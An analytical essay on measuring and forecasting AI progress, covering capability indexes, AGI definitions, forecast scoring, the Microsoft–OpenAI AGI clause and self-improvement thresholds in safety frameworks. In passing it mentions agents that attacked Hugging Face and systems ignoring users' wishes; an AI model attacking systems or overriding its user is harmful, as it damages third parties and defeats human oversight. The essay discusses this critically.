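On the index, GPT-4 scores 125.8, o1 scores 142.3 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index rose by about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, mostly while OpenAI's log-perplexity hardly changed. The index is therefore a better measure than log-perplexity of how much more people could do with the models.

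The two measures also diverged in 2026. Log-perplexity began to fall seven times as fast, but the index rose only 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, close to its usual rate. This may be because better base models now produce gains that used to come from reasoning, or because developers haven't yet drawn out everything the new base models can do. The benchmarks could also be too easy. In the example above, going from 160 to 170 raises a model's score by only ten percentage points, so small errors in the benchmark could hide much of the improvement.

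People can draw opposite conclusions from the index depending on which models they include. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used a chart of the index to argue against the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, because Mythos was not far above the index's trend. thezvi grants that public models alone could support the view that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a jump at Mythos, but says that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Marcus was writing months earlier, so his statement about Mythos can still be right. Anyone claiming that progress has or hasn't accelerated should specify whether they are including unreleased models.

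The index's main disadvantage compared with stages is that no score on it corresponds to a particular ability. Suppose one model scores 80% on a mathematics benchmark and 40% on a computer-use benchmark, while another does the reverse. If the two benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, the models get the same index score, but only the second is much use as an agent. Epoch AI's formula can predict how a typical model with a score of 167 will do on a benchmark in the index. But a buyer can't use it to find out whether a particular model will work for three days without breaking a rule, because the index has no benchmark for that.

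### A profile based on human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides mental abilities into ten categories based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists use to design intelligence tests. Each category is worth up to 10%, for a maximum score of 100%.

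| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these scores don't describe the best current systems. But they show what a profile adds to a total score, because the total more than doubled between the two models while the scores for speed, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval didn't change.

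The zero for storing memories matters a great deal for an agent. If a client says on Monday that the company never publishes customers' names, an agent that can't keep what it learns may put those names in Wednesday's draft. A buyer can see from the zero in the profile that they should ask about this, but not from a "Level 3" rating or a high score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A developer can partly fix the problem with a harness that saves notes and shows them to the model later. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide a gap in the model. They are right if the question is how closely the model resembles a human mind, but a client who wants the names kept out of the draft has no reason to care whether the model or the harness stored them.

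The total of 57% can also mislead. An AI could score 90% and still be unable to form new memories, which would be a severe disability in a person. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a stricter way to turn a profile into a level. It requires a minimum score in every family of abilities, and a system's score in each family is its lowest on any set of tests in that family. A system that excels at mathematics but has no memory would therefore not count as generally capable.

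But the lowest score doesn't reflect progress in other abilities. It is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Chojecki's rule would put both below any level that required some ability to store memories, even though their totals differ by 30 points. A developer that publishes a total or a level should therefore publish the full profile too.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

A Google DeepMind paper from March 2026 sets out a more careful way to build a profile. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, object that existing tests of progress toward AGI don't cover the whole of human cognition or compare AI with people rigorously enough. They list eight basic faculties:

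- perception
- generation, which includes speech and computer actions as well as text
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

They add problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others.

In the evaluation, testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and isolate one faculty as far as possible, and an outside body should audit the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and how uncertain each figure is.

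Suppose a system does better than 95% of the people in the sample at reasoning but only 18% at executive functions. Its developer could fairly call it a reasoner, but should expect trouble if it sells the system as an agent, because long tasks require planning. Burnell and colleagues make a similar prediction about systems that can't plan, though they say researchers still need to show how each faculty affects real work.

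The new framework's percentiles compare a system with a much broader sample of people than those in DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which cover only adults who already have the relevant skill. A system at the new framework's 50th percentile in mathematical problem solving could be far below the median mathematician.

However, if the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share would be higher, but probably still a minority. A system could therefore fail this test while being more capable overall than most people.

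The framework treats memory differently than Hendrycks and colleagues do. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools and judge how well it keeps track of information, not how it does so. An agent that keeps reliable notes in a file might score well. But they warn that a system allowed to search the internet during a history test would be showing its ability to search, not its memory.

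So far the framework is only a plan. Its published profiles are of imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are badly lacking. They think creativity is too hard to isolate and judge objectively, so instead of scoring it separately they would test abilities that contribute to it, such as switching between ways of thinking. Such a profile could suggest that a system might become an innovator, but someone would still have to check the system's ideas to find out whether any were new.

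The profile also doesn't cover what a system tends to do, such as taking risks or ignoring its user's wishes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, might have scored well on planning and problem solving. Burnell and colleagues treat these tendencies as a separate subject and say that a profile can't replace testing a system on the actual work before deployment.

### Choosing a measure

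Each of these measures is best suited to a different question.

| Question | Best measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Is a developer's base model improving, even before further training? | Log-perplexity on the same text, adjusted for how models divide it | Reasoning, tools and what the finished system can do |
| Are finished models improving faster than before? | Epoch Capabilities Index | Which abilities improved |
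| Where is a system much weaker than people? | Ability profile | Whether the weakness matters for a particular job |
| Can an agent take over this kind of work? | Agent-stage claim with its tasks, success rate and supervision stated | Abilities the work doesn't use |
| Has AI produced a new idea? | Innovator-stage claim with evidence on correctness, novelty and human help | How often the system could do it again |

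The first two rows are nearly irrelevant to a company deciding whether to delegate its bookkeeping. A profile could help the company choose what to test, such as whether the agent remembers last month's corrections, but the company should base its decision on the trial with its own accounts.

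## Using stages in forecasts and decisions

A forecast that AI will reach a stage, like a claim that it already has, leaves open which tasks count, what standard AI must meet, and who judges. Unless someone settles these in advance, the forecaster can choose them after seeing the results. Contracts and safety rules that take effect at a certain stage have the same weakness, and disputes over them are about money or whether a developer must stop.

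### Writing a forecast that can be scored

To be scored, a forecast needs an event, a deadline, a test, a judge and a rule for disputes. It also needs a probability, because a forecast that something "may" happen is consistent with either outcome.

OpenAI's aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 lacks most of these. Fortune (2026) describes a system that would choose what to study and run the experiments itself, with "less human input or supervision", which could mean that people still choose nine research questions in ten. The version below uses invented numbers.

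| Part | Rewritten forecast |
|---|---|
| Event | An OpenAI system produces at least 5 acceptable papers from 20 broad topics, choosing the exact question each time |
| Deadline | All runs finish by March 31, 2028 |
| Test | Outside researchers pick the topics after OpenAI has finished training the model; each run gets two weeks and $20,000, with no human help |
| Judge | Three reviewers per paper, with no ties to OpenAI, who also review human papers on the same topics without knowing which are which |
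| Disputes | A referee named in advance applies the published wording and can't change it |
| If nobody runs the test | The forecast counts as wrong |
| Probability | 70% |

The second-to-last row matters because a developer controls access to its own models. If a missing test made the forecast void, OpenAI could avoid a bad result by refusing to take part. An outside forecaster should choose "void", because they can't make the company cooperate.

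The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. A single score depends mostly on luck, so the method is useful only for comparing people who have made many forecasts.

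### OpenAI's dated predictions

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world. His confidence drops with each year, and the first statement describes something he thought had already happened, although people often quote the passage as a three-year forecast.

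OpenAI's forecasts in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) were more modest. The company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond", but said it could be wrong. It also expected systems "soon" that could do tasks that take a person days or weeks. Because it gave no date for these, that forecast can't be scored.

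In October 2025, when Altman announced the dates for the research intern and the automated researcher, he called them goals and said OpenAI might fail to meet them. A company can sensibly set a goal it thinks it has a 30% chance of meeting, so missing a goal is weaker evidence of bad judgment than missing a forecast.

| Prediction | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in 2025 | True: they did useful programming | False: the best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects that October |
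| Novel insights in 2026 | True: an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May | Not shown: systems find new insights across the sciences |
| Robots in 2027 | True before Altman wrote it, since factory robots already did real tasks | Open: robots do varied jobs in places they haven't seen before |
| Very small discoveries in 2026 | True | True, but too low |
| More significant discoveries from 2028 | True early, in mathematics | Open for other fields, and with no end date it can't fail |
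| Research intern by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | Not shown: unaided work on tasks of several days, confirmed by outsiders |
| Automated researcher by March 2028 | Open | Open |

Four of the seven forecasts were due by the end of 2026, and all four are true on the loose reading, but only one is true on the strict reading. If "will likely" means 75%, Altman's sentence about 2026 gets a Brier score of 0.06 on the loose reading and would get 0.56 on the strict one if the year ends without such a system. The choice of reading therefore affects the score far more than whether he meant 70% or 80%.

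The loose reading is fairer for novel insights, because Altman didn't claim that they would come in every field. He deserves credit for that forecast, which many people doubted at the time. His sentence about robots deserves no credit on any reading. Soon after the post appeared, thezvi remarked in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that the boldness of that sentence depended on the "may" and on what would count as a task.

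The claim that the intern stage has been reached is harder to trust, because OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged whether it was met. But OpenAI's definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, so outsiders could test the claim if they had access to the system.

OpenAI's vague forecast of discoveries went wrong in the other direction, by being too cautious. A reader who planned around "very small" discoveries in 2026 would have been unprepared for a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that September.

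### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses narrower milestones than OpenAI's levels. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
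| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first definition comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). It has an advantage over a list of tasks because a company weighing this choice would have to consider everything its engineers do. An older milestone, the "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, required AI to do the coding involved in AI research at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. The older definition is more precise but ties the forecast to one number.

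The newer definition has two drawbacks. No company really faces the choice, so someone has to guess what it would decide. The definition is also easier to meet than the usual description of the automated coder, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives as "full automation of coding". Suppose engineers and AI together produce 100 units of software, engineers alone would produce 40, and AI alone would produce 45. The company would keep the AI, so the AI meets the definition, even though the company would lose more than half its output without the engineers.

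Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the automated coder in August, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
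| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Those medians are already out of date. On November 10, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

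This is a large change for three months. In August even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters infer from METR's figures that AI has produced a 1.7-fold speedup, and the group's most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance. They were right to revise the model after such an unexpected result. But the revision depends mainly on one report, from which Anthropic redacted some key findings, and METR itself wouldn't be surprised by an overall speedup of only 1.3-fold. The forecasters also say that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors. Their new forecast is therefore worth attention as a warning, but there isn't enough evidence to put much confidence in its specific dates.

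The group's work is more useful than most because they grade their own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and found that progress on those measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario began in April 2025 and had AI advance from full coding automation to superintelligence between the start and end of 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, these advances would come 32 to 51 months after the start, between late 2027 and mid-2029.

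The forecasters' grade depends on how they averaged the scores. Averaging across categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A preliminary update in July raised the headline figure to about 75%. The forecasters chose the least flattering method, which is reassuring, but an outside grader would be better.

### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

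The August forecasts offer a rough way to separate disagreements about definitions from disagreements about facts. The three forecasters used the same definition of the automated coder, but their medians spanned 26 months. Kokotajlo's medians for the automated coder and the superhuman researcher were about 13 months apart. So within this group, changing the forecaster moved the date about twice as much as changing the milestone.

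A simple model from the August update points the same way. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate:

$$\text{months until automated coder} = d \times \log_2\frac{U - 1}{u - 1}$$

Here *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift corresponding to an automated coder, and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2, 20 and 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Raising *U* to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months. Lowering *u* to 1.2, the top of the range METR had measured, adds almost a year. METR thought its measurements were biased downward, so 1.2 may be too low, but the example shows that the date depends more on how much AI helps programmers now than on the exact uplift used to define the milestone.

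Some of the remaining disagreement is hard to put into numbers. In an AI Futures Project explanation of the differences, one forecaster attributes much of the gap with Kokotajlo's forecast to a "pure vibes-level difference" about how soon better coding agents will lead to an automated coder. They also disagree about how quickly AI will improve at research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Replacing Kokotajlo's estimate with the other forecaster's lengthens the time between automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

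Forecasts of AGI depend on how the question defines it. The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. One, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a test of ambiguous pronouns and on the SAT's mathematics section, and explore an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The other requires a longer and tougher Turing test, high scores on academic and programming tests, and the ability to assemble a detailed model car from instructions. Forecasters on the site have consistently put the second date years after the first. A system that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would be AGI on most definitions, yet it wouldn't meet the second question's criteria.

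In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute instead gives its panel of AI experts descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asks them to predict which one the panel will choose when that year comes. The forecast then doesn't depend on specific tests, such as those involving a model car or a video game, that may turn out to be irrelevant. But the panelists' standards could shift by 2030, so they are partly predicting their own future opinions.

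Dates from these sources are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same event. A reader who sees "AGI by 2028" and "AGI by 2045" should compare the resolution rules before concluding that one forecaster is more optimistic.

### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI depended partly on when OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract worth billions.

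According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, which Willison quotes, the companies had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is easier to check than one based on "most economically valuable work", but it measures profitability rather than capability. A very profitable system for placing advertisements might pass, while a far more capable system might fail because competition had driven prices down.

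Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A verified declaration would have had three main effects:

- Microsoft would stop receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted until 2030.
- Microsoft would no longer be the only cloud provider offering OpenAI's models to software developers.

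Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, so the panel's decision would have had fewer consequences than under the original terms.

OpenAI still had a strong incentive to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute the declaration. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was 20%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), so OpenAI would have kept an extra $2 billion of each $10 billion it earned after a verified declaration.

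The clause appears to be no longer in effect. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's license to models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison reads this as the end of the clause, and The Irish Times reports that the companies scrapped it. The announcement doesn't mention the expert panel, which seems to have no remaining role.

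A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Dates and a payment cap don't depend on how capable AI is, but both companies can tell when each has been reached.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks still attach consequences to capability levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of dangerous ability. OpenAI must sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before deploying a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

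One of those abilities is AI self-improvement. In the version OpenAI published in April 2025, a model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either a superhuman AI research scientist or new generations of models developed in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months.

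OpenAI would have to measure how much its agents help researchers to know whether a model has reached High, because the model's job title isn't enough to tell. OpenAI calls its current system an intern, which sounds less capable than a mid-career engineer, but thousands of fast interns that can handle tasks of a few days might help a researcher as much as one engineer would.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI as the plausible cause. METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to that but far below OpenAI's fivefold standard for Critical, so the same speedup could put one company at its limit and leave another well short of its own. In early November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised, in remarks reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy. As with the research intern,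 the company judges whether the threshold has been reached and also has to act on the result.

A threshold that applies to one model may not slow a company's research much. After tests in August indicated that Astra might have advanced hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted its use. Help Net Security reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by about 59% the following week, but the allocation to other models rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the drop. This is fine if the danger comes only from Astra, but it leaves a serious gap if the danger is faster AI research, since other models can help with that too.

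### Requiring proof of safeguards

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limits that would apply to every major developer. Constantin reports that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

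This proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to wait when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is. A rule that restricts only models shown to be dangerous would let them continue. A common rule would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. OpenAI says it faced a real disadvantage when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September.

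However, the proposal lacks most of what a forecast needs to be scorable. It doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In Pachocki's version a week earlier, as reported by Reuters in The Standard, developers would be held at the limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", which he didn't name.

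The suggested measure, perplexity, can be quantified. But chain-of-thought reasoning and better harnesses can make a system much more capable without changing its perplexity, so a developer could respect the limit and still build something far more powerful. Pachocki allows for this by proposing "perplexity and other measurements", but those other measurements will need to be specified in as much detail as the first. By Pachocki's estimate, time is also short, because AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

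### Who gains from calling Astra AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Jensen Huang, CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, also called Astra AGI. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* notes that Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, which, if true, means Astra was not the first system to achieve it.

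Jon Martindale, who wrote the article, says Astra is not AGI and thinks OpenAI has commercial motives for presenting it as it does. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public and faces cheaper rivals, and he suggests that calls for legislation might slow those rivals down. Nvidia also gains if customers believe that AGI has arrived and runs on its chips.

At the start of 2026, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel and could have cost Microsoft its revenue share. By September 2026 the clause was gone, and Brockman could state his belief without starting a contractual dispute. He risked little by doing so, which makes his statement weaker evidence than it might seem. But saying that a model had reached Critical for self-improvement would oblige OpenAI to add safeguards or stop. A company in this position has reasons to use the term "AGI" early in public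 and to apply its own safety thresholds late.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe two traps that fit this dispute. One is the illusion that people who use the word AGI agree on what it means. The other is that incentives or luck can lead a field to adopt goals with little scientific merit. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead. Specific goals would help with Astra, though they can also be self-serving if the developer chooses them, as in the research intern example.

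A company can profit from a true statement, so motives can't show whether Brockman or Martindale is right. The answer depends more on the definition of AGI. Astra easily qualifies for anyone who, like Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, mainly requires breadth, but OpenAI's own charter requires much more. Astra passes fewer than half of the professional tasks on Agents' Last Exam, and nobody has published results for it on a broad set of real jobs. Brockman's claim is therefore unproven under the charter's definition, and OpenAI is best placed to supply the missing evidence.
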